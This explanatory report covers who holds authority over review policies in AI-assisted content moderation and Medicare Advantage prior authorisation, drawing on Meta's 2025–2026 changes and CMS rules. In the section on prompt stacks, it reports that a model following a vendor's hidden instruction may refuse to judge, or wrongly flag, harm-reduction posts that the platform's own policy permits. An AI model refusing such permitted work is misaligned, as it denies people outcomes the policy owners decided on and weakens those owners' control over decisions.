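# Governing the Policies Behind AI-Assisted Review: Authority, Versions and Audits

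## Reviewing cases against a written policy with people and models

AI-assisted review uses human reviewers and machine-learning models to decide cases under written rules. Social media companies use it to decide which posts to take down, health insurers use it to review requests for treatment, and law firms use it to find the documents they have to hand over in a lawsuit. In each field, somebody writes the rules, a model sorts or decides a large share of the cases, and people decide some of the others and check a sample.

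The *review policy* is the set of written rules, including internal guidance, that reviewers must follow when deciding a case. The *policy owner* is the person or committee with authority to approve changes to it. In a large system it can be hard to identify the text that settled a given case, because the public rule, the reviewers' manual and the engineers' instructions to the model are separate documents, and different teams may edit them at different times.

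Platform moderation means checking what users post against a platform's rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes its rules as the Community Standards, and its staff debate changes to them at an internal policy meeting. An outside body, the Oversight Board, takes up a small number of disputed cases and advises the company. Nobody could do this work by hand at Meta's volume. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in three months, of which it removed less than 1%. A wrong removal silences somebody who broke no rule, and a missed violation leaves a scam or a threat in front of its targets.

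Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. It is common in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's own health plan for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. A doctor's office sends the insurer a request with clinical notes, and the insurer compares it with coverage criteria. Medicare's coverage rules come first, but insurers may write internal criteria where those rules leave the matter open. Software can sort requests or recommend an outcome, but a physician or another qualified professional must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. If the insurer upholds the denial on a first appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer. The patient waits in the meantime, so even an error that the insurer later corrects can do harm.

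### One case from intake to appeal

Suppose a platform's rules ban the sale of prescription drugs, and a user posts a photo of pill bottles with the caption "clearing out the cabinet, message me".

The post enters review if automated detection flags it or another user reports it. Platforms choose how much to rely on each. During 2025, Meta aimed its automated detection at illegal content and severe violations and relied more on user reports for less severe ones, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). A post that is neither flagged nor reported never reaches a reviewer, so later checks on reviewers' decisions won't find it. Insurers mostly avoid this problem because the doctor's request opens the case.

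Next, a model gives the post a score, say 0.80 for "drug sale". In the setup Meta (2022) described, a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team. If that system removes posts that score 0.95 or higher and queues those from 0.60 up to 0.95 for people, the pill post goes to a person. Models can also shorten the queue. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta used language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) to take posts out of the human review queue when it was sure that they broke no rule.

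The reviewer can remove the post, leave it up, or escalate it, which means passing it to someone with more authority. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) draws on earlier fieldwork to describe the typical contract moderator, who judges hundreds of items a day at a few seconds each, from memory, under complex policies that change often. People working under these conditions are likely to develop shortcuts.

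Some time later, a quality team may draw the post in a random sample and label it again. Meta says the people who label its samples sometimes make mistakes, so it may have two people look at a sample and a third break ties. A more demanding check is to test both reviewers and models against a *gold set*, a collection of cases that the policy's own experts have labelled.

Finally, the user can appeal. Appeals are useful evidence about errors, but they mostly reveal wrongful removals, because people whose posts are removed have a reason to complain and a seller whose illegal offer stays up does not. Patients likewise appeal denials, not approvals. A platform that judged its reviewers by successful appeals alone would learn very little about missed violations.

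### Four things people call "the policy"

People would give different answers if asked for the platform's policy on the pill post. A member of the public would quote the published rule, which bans selling prescription drugs. A team leader would open the internal guidance, which might tell reviewers to treat a post as an offer if it shows a drug and invites contact. An engineer would point to the model's prompt (the text given to the language model with each case) or to the 0.95 threshold. Someone who watched the reviewers work for a week might find that they leave up any post that doesn't show a price.

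The review policy includes the published rule and the binding guidance. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes such documents as a hierarchy, from platform-wide principles down to product-specific policies and detailed labelling guidelines. The prompt and the threshold are means of applying the policy, though omitting an exception from the prompt in effect repeals it. Practice is what the reviewers do, and a *deviation* is a departure from the policy that governed the case. Deviations can be random, varying from one reviewer to the next, or systematic, such as a price habit that the whole floor shares.

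Any one of the four can change while the others stay the same. If an engineer lowers the removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.75, the system removes the pill post without a human decision, even though the wording of the rules hasn't changed. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) assures users that the company's Community Standards are staying the same and that "the only thing changing is the way we enforce these policies". That may well be accurate, but it covers only the published policy, and a user can lose a post through a change in any of the other three.

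### How a policy gets into a model

In the older method, policy staff write guidelines, reviewers label many posts under them, and engineers train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to match those labels. The classifier receives only the reviewers' decisions, never the policy text, so if reviewers let through every post without a price, it can learn that habit along with the rule.

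Labels have an advantage that Palla and colleagues call statistical smoothing: one annotator's mistake hardly matters among thousands of labels, though a mistake that most annotators share will survive the averaging. Training on labels works poorly when the guidelines change. Relabelling the old data is often impractical, as the same paper notes, so the training set can contain decisions made under rules that no longer apply.

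The newer method, called "policy-as-prompt" in the paper's title, gives a language model the policy text along with the case, and sometimes a few examples of violating and permitted posts. Changing the policy then requires editing the prompt, but not retraining the model. This is very attractive to policy owners because a rule approved in the morning could govern decisions by the afternoon.

Language models respond to the formatting and length of a text as well as its meaning. Palla and colleagues at Spotify cite experiments by other researchers in which a model's performance changed when bullet points replaced paragraphs, or when capitalisation or spacing changed. In other experiments, performance fell as the input grew longer, well before it reached the model's maximum. Two prompts with the same rules can therefore produce different decisions on the same post. There is also no large set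 of labels to compensate for a badly phrased sentence.

To check whether a prompt conveys what the policy owner meant, teams mostly compare the model's decisions with human labels or expert judgments. So prompting removes labels from training but still needs them for testing. There, labellers who systematically deviate from the policy cause a different problem, because they make a model that follows it look wrong. Palla and colleagues add that if teams can't track changes to the prompt, they will struggle to audit the resulting decisions.

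### Meta's move to language models in 2026

On 19 March Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement and rely less on outside vendors. The new tools use large language models, and the vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said a system would take over only after it had consistently performed better than current methods. In one early test, Meta reported, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts.

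In June the Financial Times reported a faster pace than "the next few years" suggests. According to that report, as summarized in Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The half refers only to work that used to go to people, not to all moderation, since older automated systems were already making decisions without them. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates that half to 2025. If the date is right, the replacement was well under way before the March announcement.

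The newspaper's informants said the motive was to save billions of dollars to help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denies this and cites quality instead. Insiders also complained that the models removed or hid harmless posts and that the company lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta also disputes.

Heise reports that engineers trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. These systems therefore learn from reviewers' judgments, as the older classifiers did, and including a policy text in the prompt would not by itself show that the model based its decision on that text. Heise also reports that Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Such a switch can change outcomes even if the rules and prompts stay the same.

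Staff criticism grew in the autumn. On 25 November Aisha Down reported in the Guardian that several employees linked Meta's push for AI moderation to mass layoffs. One spoke of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people, in a passage reproduced in Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026). According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), the employees said that the systems misjudge context, above all outside English, and that users now find it much harder to reach a person who can reverse a decision. Some employees found the systems opaque themselves. According to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), language models run alongside older classifiers, and one employee said that thousands of shifting variables make the reasons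 for some decisions very hard to establish.

In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta responded that its latest tests show the systems making 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average "when enforcing against violating content", while finding 10% more actual violations. The Financial Times had published the same two figures in June.

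Outside evidence is limited. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Infobae reports that 514 of them were on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in all of 2025, while other accounts attribute all 657 to Meta. Both counts include only cases that one organisation managed to document, and a takedown is not necessarily an error. Meta says, for instance, that most of the account removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules.

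The employees and the company could both be right. For example, human reviewers might get 10 decisions in 100 wrong in every language, while the new system gets 8 in 100 wrong in the languages that supply nine-tenths of the cases and 15 in 100 wrong in the rest. The system would average 8.7 mistakes per 100 decisions, 13% fewer than the human reviewers, but speakers of the smaller languages would face 50% more mistakes than before.

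### What counts as a mistake

In figures like these, a mistake is a disagreement with a reference answer. If the model removes the pill post, the removal is correct under the internal guidance, because the post shows a drug and invites contact. But it counts as an error if the reference is the judgment of experienced reviewers who leave up anything without a price. Until Meta names the reference, "13% fewer mistakes" could mean that the models follow the policy better than ordinary reviewers do, or that they agree more often with a favoured group of reviewers.

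Meta compares a system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deployment, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. It is unclear whether the 13% comes from that comparison. Infobae found no independent verification and no account of how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it covered.

The meaning of "13% fewer mistakes" is also unclear. Suppose that human reviewers remove 100 posts, 90 rightly and 10 wrongly. A model that finds 10% more violations removes 99 posts rightly. If the phrase refers to the number of wrongful removals, that number falls from 10 to 8.7. If it refers to the share of removals that are wrong, the share falls from 10% to 8.7%, but the number of wrongful removals falls only to about 9.4 because the model removes more posts. The phrase might also include missed violations, in which case neither calculation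 applies.

Meta's regular reports are more explicit and define enforcement precision as correct removals divided by all removals. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Multiplying the number of removals by the error rate gives an estimate of how many permitted posts the company took down, which is roughly the method in Meta's *False Positive Volume*. At 90% precision, a million removals include 100,000 errors. Precision doesn't count missed violations, so a platform that removed only the most blatant posts would score close to 100%.

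Even a well-defined measure depends on the people who supply the labels. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured share of Instagram views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples, so users need not have posted anything different. The measured accuracy of a model scored against the old labels could also have risen or fallen over those months without any change in the model's decisions.

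Soon after the March announcement, the Oversight Board's co-chairs asked Meta to publish its test results. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, also called for independent oversight and regular audits of how the models perform. Meta has said it will use AI to help measure how common violations are, starting with its next reports, so models may soon help produce both the reference and the decisions.

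## Who has the authority to change a review policy

In the pill-bottle example, reviewers who leave up every drug post that doesn't list a price are deviating from the policy. If the policy owner adds a price condition to the internal guidance, the same decisions follow the policy, because somebody with authority has adopted the reviewers' habit as a rule. So an organisation that wants to check its reviewers or models has to know who holds that authority, and over which texts.

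### What a charter has to settle

A charter is the document that assigns this authority. It can be a page long, but it has to answer some awkward questions:

- Who may propose a change? Reviewers see the gaps first, and they are usually the people furthest from the policy team.
- Whom must the proposer consult, and can any of those people block the change or only object to it?
- Who approves it? If a committee does, how many members must be present, and how do they vote?
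- Who may change the policy in an emergency, and when does that change lapse?
- Who may edit the prompt, the thresholds and the reviewers' guidance?

Organisations tend to describe the first two in public. The emergency question is easy to neglect, because an urgent rule with no end date becomes permanent without normal approval. The last question is the newest, because when reviewers made all the decisions, a change had to reach them as an instruction they could read and question. Now an edit to a prompt or a threshold can change thousands of decisions without any reviewer hearing of it.

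### Meta's Policy Forum

Meta discusses changes to its Community Standards at a recurring meeting called the Policy Forum, formerly the Product Policy Forum. According to Meta's *How we update the Community Standards*, the Global Operations team, whose staff and contractors enforce the rules, can prompt a change by reporting trends or rules that need clarifying. Research teams contribute data on users' views, and outside groups or journalists sometimes notice gaps in the rules. The Content Policy team develops the standards, while an Integrity team assesses what a change would do worldwide and builds the technology to enforce it.

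Meta's *Product Policy Forum Minutes* sets out the original procedure. The forum met every two weeks. Policy staff first gave a "heads up", a short presentation of an issue they planned to work on. They then collected views from inside and outside the company, analysed data and prepared options. At a later meeting, subject experts presented a recommendation for the larger group to discuss. That group included lawyers, product managers, counterterrorism specialists and operations staff. Meta promised to publish minutes after each forum.

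For the pill post, the heads-up might be that reviewers disagree about drug photos without a price. Staff would then talk to pharmacists, addiction charities and the police, and count how many posts each option would remove. They might recommend treating any photo of prescription drugs as an offer if the caption invites contact.

Meta's current description of the process keeps this order but is less specific about timing. The forum now meets "on a regular basis", and proposals reach it only after consultation and research. Meta publishes the minutes once the new policy has launched, and launch dates vary. It also notes the change in a public change log. An outsider who relies on the minutes therefore learns of a proposal too late to influence it, and a proposal that never launches may leave no public minutes.

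Meta says a good deal about who gets a hearing at the forum, but it does not say in either account who makes the decision or who owns the policy. Experts make recommendations and the group discusses them, but Meta does not mention a vote, a chair or a person who signs.

### The changes of 7 January 2025

Meta's changes in early 2025 partly show who has the authority to change a review policy. On 7 January, the company announced a rewrite of its Hate Speech policy, which it renamed Hateful Conduct. It deleted a rule against denying that a protected group exists. It also allowed users to call for excluding people from restrooms and sports based on sex or gender, and to allege mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Meta also cut back automated detection of less severe violations.

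Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, decided on sweeping changes after visiting Donald Trump over Thanksgiving, according to the New York Times report *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's Sprint to Remake Meta for the Trump Era*, by Isaac, Frenkel and Conger. He picked a handful of senior policy and communications executives, who worked out the details in video meetings and late-night group chats. The report relies on four anonymous current and former employees and advisers. According to a passage from it quoted by Gruber (2025), policy shifts at Meta generally take months, but this one took six weeks and surprised even Meta's policy and integrity staff. The Oversight Board had no warning either, as Hetzner reported in *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision* (2025).

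In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), a decision that April on two posts about transgender people, the Oversight Board wrote that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". For changes this large, Meta would ordinarily use the forum to check for harm to people's rights and consult those affected. The Board complained that Meta had published nothing about whether it had made such checks.

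The Board mainly criticized how Meta had made the changes. It upheld Meta's decisions to leave both posts up and found the updated rules clear and accessible as they applied to the two cases. It also objected to one term, "transgenderism", which it did not consider neutral.

The decision also shows that the old procedure was less open than it looked. Before January, the published rule allowed calls for gender-based exclusion only from health and support groups. Unpublished guidance told reviewers to allow calls for exclusion from sports as well. Only Meta's internal teams could allow such calls for bathrooms, after escalation. A user relying on the public rule would have been wrong about both. The January changes published both exceptions and told all reviewers to apply the bathroom exception themselves. The hurried process therefore made the rule more transparent on this point, which a majority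 of the Board welcomed, but it also removed a check by specialists.

Meta told the Board that publishing the bathroom exception improved transparency and made the rule simpler to enforce. The revised policy says that Meta wants to allow insulting or exclusionary language in political and religious debate, including debate about transgender rights and immigration. As for the missing checks, Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), a case page that the company updated in June 2025, says that Meta did assess the risks beforehand and considered, for example, that other policies and user reports could still deal with harmful posts. The page says little else about the assessment, so readers can't judge how thorough it was.

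Gruber explains the speed differently. He thinks a company uses a long process with many participants when it wants a change to be as uncontroversial as possible, and a small team when it knows the change will be controversial. This seems to describe how executives behave, but it is less convincing as a justification for using a small team, because the people affected are most likely to know something that a handful of executives do not when a change is controversial.

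The Board had little power to change any of this. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but Meta only has to reply to its policy recommendations. Meta marked all four recommendations in this case as "assessing feasibility". Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* treated the reply as a refusal, but Meta had said it was considering several possible updates to the language, without committing to any.

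The episode suggests that the chief executive could act as the policy owner whenever he chose. The forum could advise him, but he could also decide without consulting it.

### The Medicare Advantage committee

The chief executive of an insurer can't change the review policies of its Medicare Advantage plans alone. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires a committee to approve the policies these plans use for *utilization management*. This term covers an insurer's methods of checking whether care is necessary, such as prior authorisation.

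CMS used to accept the approval of the plan's medical director as sufficient. In April 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that plans had denied some requests that met Medicare's coverage rules and had wrongly denied others because of errors that better processes or systems could probably have prevented. CMS (2023) cited this report when it explained why plans needed "guardrails". *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (CMS, 2023) introduced the committee requirement, which is now section 422.137 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current wording is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code.

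The medical director leads the committee, and most of its members must be practising physicians. At least one of these physicians must be independent of the insurer and free of conflicts of interest, and at least one must be an expert in the care of elderly or disabled people. The members must represent various clinical specialties. The committee must document how it checked these requirements, and an objective party must decide whether a member's financial interests amount to a conflict.

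Suppose an insurer wants patients to try six weeks of physiotherapy before it will pay for a knee scan. The committee must first check whether Medicare's rules allow the extra condition, because it may not approve criteria that break them. It must also consider current clinical guidelines. If it approves the condition, it must put its reasons in writing and give them to CMS on request. Since 1 January 2024, insurers have not been allowed to use such a condition until the committee approves it. The committee must then review the policy at least once a year and drop the requirement if these scans no longer need checking in advance.

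The regulation leaves much to the insurer. It sets no quorum, voting rule or emergency procedure. The independent physician has a seat but no veto, and the other physicians may all work for the insurer. CMS is a little stricter in the neighbouring section on *step therapy*, in which a patient must try one drug before the plan covers another. That section requires the committee to include an independent physician and an independent pharmacist, both free of ties to the plan and to drug manufacturers.

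Insurers can also split the work between several bodies. At UnitedHealthcare, one committee approves which services are added to or removed from the prior authorisation lists, and it refers appropriate matters to a separate committee on Medicare Advantage policy. The lists matter at least as much as the criteria. If knee scans come off the list, patients no longer need approval in advance, so there is no request to refuse under the physiotherapy condition.

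In April 2026, CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) removed three requirements on health equity, meaning fair access to care for different groups of patients. The committee no longer needs a member with expertise in health equity, and it no longer has to analyse each year how the plan's policies affect equity. The insurer no longer has to post that analysis publicly. CMS listed these among rules it considered duplicative and burdensome, and cited an executive order on deregulation. The amendment took effect on 1 June, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2027 and Certain Contract Year 2026 Policy* (2026).

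An insurer may keep the expert and the analysis, but section 422.137 no longer requires anyone to publish any of the committee's work. Another section still requires plans to publish their internal coverage criteria, so a patient can find the physiotherapy condition. The committee's reasons for that condition go only to CMS, if CMS asks for them.

### Comparing the two bodies

Neither body is very independent. Everyone Meta lists as taking part in the forum is an employee, and outsiders give their views beforehand. The Medicare committee includes at least one outsider, a physician who can be outvoted but who sees a new policy before it affects any patient. The Oversight Board is far more independent, but it found out about the January changes when Meta announced them.

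Their speed is harder to compare. The forum's process usually takes months, while the Medicare rule sets no timetable beyond the yearly review, so an insurer could convene its committee every week. The more important difference is who suffers while a proposal waits. Section 422.137 bars an insurer from using an unapproved requirement but lets it drop one at any time. While the physiotherapy condition waits for approval, patients get their scans without it, so delay mostly protects them. On a platform, delay can hurt people whether the proposal is to add a rule or remove one, because scams stay up while a rule is missing and permitted posts keep coming down under a bad one.

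The two also differ in legal force. Meta's forum is a company practice, and when Zuckerberg bypassed it, the Board could only make recommendations. An insurer that bypassed its committee would be breaking a federal regulation. That regulation protects the committee from the insurer, but the regulator can still rewrite the committee's duties, as CMS did in April. CMS did have to propose the change publicly first. Wakely's *Summary of CMSs Contract Year 2027 Proposed Rule for Medicare Programs* (2026) included the planned repeal in January 2026, so anyone who objected had notice well before it became final, whereas Meta's users had none.

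### How authority leaks

Both bodies approve texts, but outcomes can change while the texts stay the same. An engineer can lower the removal threshold for drug sales from 0.95 to 0.75 without changing anything a committee would vote on, and the effect can be larger than that of most amendments a policy committee considers. If 10,000 posts a day score between the two values and a fifth of them break no rule, the system will now delete 2,000 permitted posts a day that a person would previously have reviewed first.

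An engineer can also change policy by editing the prompt, without intending to. Suppose the guidance treats a drug photo as an offer if the caption "invites contact". Users complain about wrongful removals, so an engineer changes the prompt to "clearly invites buyers to make contact", probably thinking of this as a bug fix. The complaints drop, but "message me" may no longer count, and the platform has narrowed its ban on drug sales.

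In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) examine how policy-as-prompt affects the governance of online communities. They worry that a policy which specialists have debated, tested and adjusted with moderators is compressed into one text written for a machine. Whoever writes the prompt then makes the judgments that several groups of people used to make.

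They also point out that the customer's prompt can be one of several layers of instructions that a language model receives, which they call a "prompt stack". The instructions of the company that developed the model rank first, followed by those of the business using it and then those of the end user. Developers design their models to follow the higher layer when two layers conflict. A platform that buys a model from a vendor is therefore adding its policy to instructions that it didn't write and may not be able to read.

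For example, the platform might allow posts that explain how to avoid an overdose because its committee decided that such advice saves lives, but the vendor might have instructed the model to treat discussion of drug doses as dangerous. The model may then mark the posts as violations, or refuse to judge them, even though the platform's prompt clearly permits them. If the vendor later tightens its instruction, outcomes on the platform may change again, and the committee may not know why.

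How often a vendor's instruction overrides a moderation rule is unknown. The paper is a short conceptual argument that draws on other people's experiments, and it doesn't count such cases. Many moderation questions, such as whether a post is spam, probably never bring the layers into conflict. Meta's reported move from Google's Gemini to its own model would put both layers inside one company, but that helps only if somebody there has authority over both.

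In volunteer-run communities, moderators often write the rules themselves, argue about them more or less in the open and revise them as the community changes. If a model applies the rules, Neumann and colleagues expect some moderators to keep the prompt secret so that people can't evade it. Communities might also reword their rules so that the model handles them well. The members would still formally own the rules, but the prompt's author and the model's developer would have a lot of influence over what those rules can be.

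The paper concludes that language models should only assist human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for what it does. The leaks alone don't justify that conclusion, since an organisation could also respond by bringing prompts and thresholds under its charter, so that a named person answers for every edit. But the paper is right that a better prompt won't fix the problem, because whoever writes it doesn't control the vendor's layer and may have no mandate to interpret the policy.

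Medicare's rule has a similar gap. Section 422.137 covers "policies and procedures" but does not mention software. If an insurer changes the score at which its system recommends a denial, it could argue that no policy has changed, while a patient could fairly reply that the criteria have. CMS's *Medicare Part C Utilization Management (UM) Audit Protocol and Data Request* would have required insurers to hand over decision trees and algorithms along with the committee's minutes, but CMS did not finalise the audit tools.

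### Tiered approval

If every edit that could change an outcome went to the committee, the committee in a busy system would receive dozens a week. It would either become a bottleneck or start approving edits without reading them.

Delay also harms people. During the UK riots in the summer of 2024, Meta used emergency measures, including designating the country a high-risk location on 6 August. By then, users had already published all three of the posts that the Oversight Board later examined, each of which called for violence against immigrants or Muslims. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board found that Meta had acted too late. In decisions published the same day, it also criticised Meta for rushing the January changes. The two criticisms are compatible because a riot calls for someone who can act within hours, while a permanent change to the hate speech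 rules could have waited for the forum.

The usual compromise is tiered approval, in which the organisation sorts changes by importance and gives each tier its own approver. YouTube describes a version of this in a post on how it develops policies. A new policy goes to a group of executives from across the company, then to the chief product officer and the chief executive for final sign-off. If teams keep disagreeing about where to draw the line, the proposal goes back to the start. Testing the enforcement guidelines on moderators can take a few more months. For smaller matters, the heads of trust and safety meet quality managers every week to discuss difficult decisions, and staff draft small changes to the guidelines where they find a gap.

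YouTube says it acted quickly to ban claims linking 5G to Covid-19 after those claims led people to damage phone masts in the UK. It doesn't say who approved the ban or whether it had an end date.

End dates matter because urgent rules usually get little testing. Suppose an emergency rule removes 1,000 illegal drug offers a day, along with 300 permitted posts. If the platform waits two weeks for its committee to meet, 14,000 offers stay up. If it adopts the rule at once and nobody reviews it for 90 days, it takes down 27,000 permitted posts. With a 14-day limit, it would take down 4,200 permitted posts before the committee had to decide whether removing the drug offers justified those losses. The committee might well decide to keep the rule.

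A charter for the platform in the pill example could look like this:

| Change | Who approves it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| New ban or new exception | Policy committee, then a senior executive | Consultation first, published reasons afterwards |
| Clarification of reviewers' guidance | Head of policy | The committee sees a list every month |
| Edit to a prompt or threshold | An engineer and a policy specialist together | Trial on past cases; the committee decides if more than 1 outcome in 1,000 changes |
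| New model, or new version from a vendor | Head of policy | Same trial and same limit |
| Emergency rule | One named executive on call | Lapses after 14 days unless the committee adopts it |

The third and fourth rows deal with the leaks. They sort a change by its effect on decisions, so the engineer who lowers the threshold to 0.75 has to go to the committee. The fourth row helps only if the vendor announces its changes. To catch unannounced changes, the platform would have to repeat the trial at regular intervals.

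People can get around tiers. A manager in a hurry can call a new exception a clarification, as someone at Meta may have done with the sports exception, though the Board's decision doesn't explain how it got into the guidance. An engineer can make five small edits that each stay under the limit, which adding up the changes over a quarter would catch. A limit based on the average can also miss a large effect on a small group of posts. If one post in a hundred is in Welsh, an edit that changes a tenth of the Welsh outcomes and no others changes exactly 1 outcome in 1,000 overall. Only edits that change more than 1 in 1,000 need a vote, so this one would pass without one. To catch it, the platform would have to apply the limit to each language separately.

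An internal charter cannot bind a chief executive who is free to rewrite it, but it can require anyone who bypasses the committee to sign the change personally and publish the reasons on the day it takes effect. Under such a rule, Meta could have made the same changes on 7 January 2025, but it would have had to publish its risk assessment with them.

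## How hard cases lead to policy revisions

A charter assigns the authority to change a review policy, but the reason for a change usually comes from a case that a reviewer or a model couldn't decide or decided badly. A *hard case* is one that the policy does not settle, settles in two conflicting ways, or settles in a way the policy's owner may not have intended.

In a small company, reviewers can ask the policy's writers about a hard case directly, because both often belong to the same team. *Policy Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes a weekly "edge cases" meeting where moderators and policy staff discuss content they found hard to judge, in order to clarify the rules. A platform with thousands of reviewers in several countries can't hold that meeting, so it needs a process to detect hard cases, work out what makes each one hard (triage),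 get a decision from someone with authority, revise the policy if the policy is at fault, and send the waiting cases back to the queue.

### Detection

Reviewers escalate cases they are unsure about, often with a note on what puzzles them, which no automatic signal provides. But they have to notice that they are unsure, and a contract moderator has a few seconds per item. A reviewer who has learned to leave up every drug post that doesn't mention a price won't doubt those decisions, and so won't escalate them.

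Low model confidence takes little extra work to collect, since the classifier already scores every post, but it is a crude signal of unclear policy. The pill-bottle post might score 0.80 because the photo is blurred, even if the policy is clear.

A platform could instead ask a language model whether it has enough information to decide. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 2,166 pairs of images and text, using rules drawn from the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. Experts had classed 1,248 of the pairs as *underdetermined*, meaning that a missing fact about the audience or purpose could change the outcome. The best model scored 64.5 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to underdetermined pairs and the rest, while two trained experts averaged 88.9 on a smaller set.

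Lu and colleagues suspect that strong models make a decision when they should withhold one. GPT-5.4 was right in 10.6% of cases where the text, the image and the two together were all insufficient for a decision. But it was right in only 16.2% of cases where all three were sufficient, so overconfidence doesn't seem to be its only problem. Newer models may do better.

Disagreement between a reviewer and a model can expose a reviewer who is confidently wrong. Such disagreement is less useful if the model learned from that reviewer's colleagues, because the model may share their habits.

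Measuring disagreement among models requires no human labels, so a platform can do it across the whole queue. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured it with *vote entropy* in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*. If p is the share of models choosing a given label and n is the number of models, the score is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the labels and divided by log₂ n. It is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each chooses a different label. With six models and only two options, remove or leave up, a 5–1 split scores 0.25 and a 3–3 split scores the maximum of 0.39. A platform should therefore rank its cases by this score rather than wait for a value like 0.5, which six models can't reach on a two-way decision.

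The models should come from different providers, because He et al. found that predictions varied much more across providers than among one provider's models. Asking a model to imitate different experts produced little variation.

Overturned appeals are the easiest cases to learn from because someone with authority has already given the answer. But they come late, and on a platform they mostly concern wrongful removals.

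### Opinion or error

When two reviewers disagree, the policy may be unclear, or one of them may have made a mistake. Lawyers have debated which explanation applies in *e-discovery*, the search for documents that a party must hand over in a lawsuit. In one study, pairs of review teams agreed on only 66% to 85% of the documents. Some commentators concluded that relevance was a matter of opinion, with no correct answers to test reviewers against.

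In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) examined disputed documents, expecting to find that most were borderline. They began with a game in which eleven volunteers, mostly well-known e-discovery lawyers and judges, tried to pick out which of 25 T-shaped figures were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. A ruler would have shown the correct answer for every figure, so wide disagreement doesn't prove that a question has no right answer.

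The main evidence came from a 2009 exercise run by the Text Retrieval Conference, a US government research programme. Law students and contract lawyers judged 49,285 documents against seven mock requests. Research teams that had searched the same collection could appeal any judgment, and a senior lawyer who had written the guidelines for that request made the final ruling. The teams appealed 2,976 judgments and won 89% of the appeals.

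Grossman and Cormack took up to 50 overturned judgments of each kind for each request and sorted the documents into "clearly responsive", "clearly non-responsive" and "arguable". One request asked for documents about shredding or deleting evidence. An email that used "rip it to shreds" figuratively was clearly non-responsive, while a message about deleting spare copies of a credit list was arguable. Across all seven requests, the senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly 90% of the sample and clearly wrong in about 5%, and only about 5% of the documents were arguable.

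If moderation is similar, most disagreements call for feedback to a reviewer, and a platform that amended its policy after each one would fill it with rules against careless mistakes. The share of arguable cases could well be higher in moderation, though, because few moderators work under the conditions of the seven requests, each of which had its own guidelines, with their author available to rule on appeals.

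The study is also limited because Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one of the requests, so she and Cormack were partly judging her own work. On ten documents from that request, Cormack disagreed with her or found the answer arguable. When she reviewed those ten again without seeing the earlier answers, she repeated her original ruling on only five. They were the most doubtful of about a hundred documents, so the result is weak evidence about her rulings in general. But it suggests that even the final authority may answer a hard case differently on another day, which is a good reason to write the answer down.

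"Error" also covers more than carelessness. The senior lawyer overturned 54% of the reviewers' "responsive" decisions for a request about energy schedules and bids, compared with 2.5% for one about fantasy football. Most of the energy reversals in the sample were clear-cut, but when half the decisions are wrong in the same direction, the guidelines or the training probably contributed.

### Triage

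The team that receives a hard case has to find the cause before anyone drafts an amendment. The order of the tests matters because a missing fact or a simple mistake can look like an ambiguity.

| Possible cause | Test | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Fill in the missing fact in each plausible way. Does the outcome change? | Obtain the fact, then decide |
| Reviewer error | Ask an expert who hasn't seen the decision. Can a reasonable person argue for both outcomes? If not, somebody made a mistake | Correct the decision and tell the reviewer |
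| Gap | Look for a clause that covers the case. Is there none? | Write a clause |
| Ambiguous term | Replace the term with each of its possible meanings. Does the outcome change? | Define the term |
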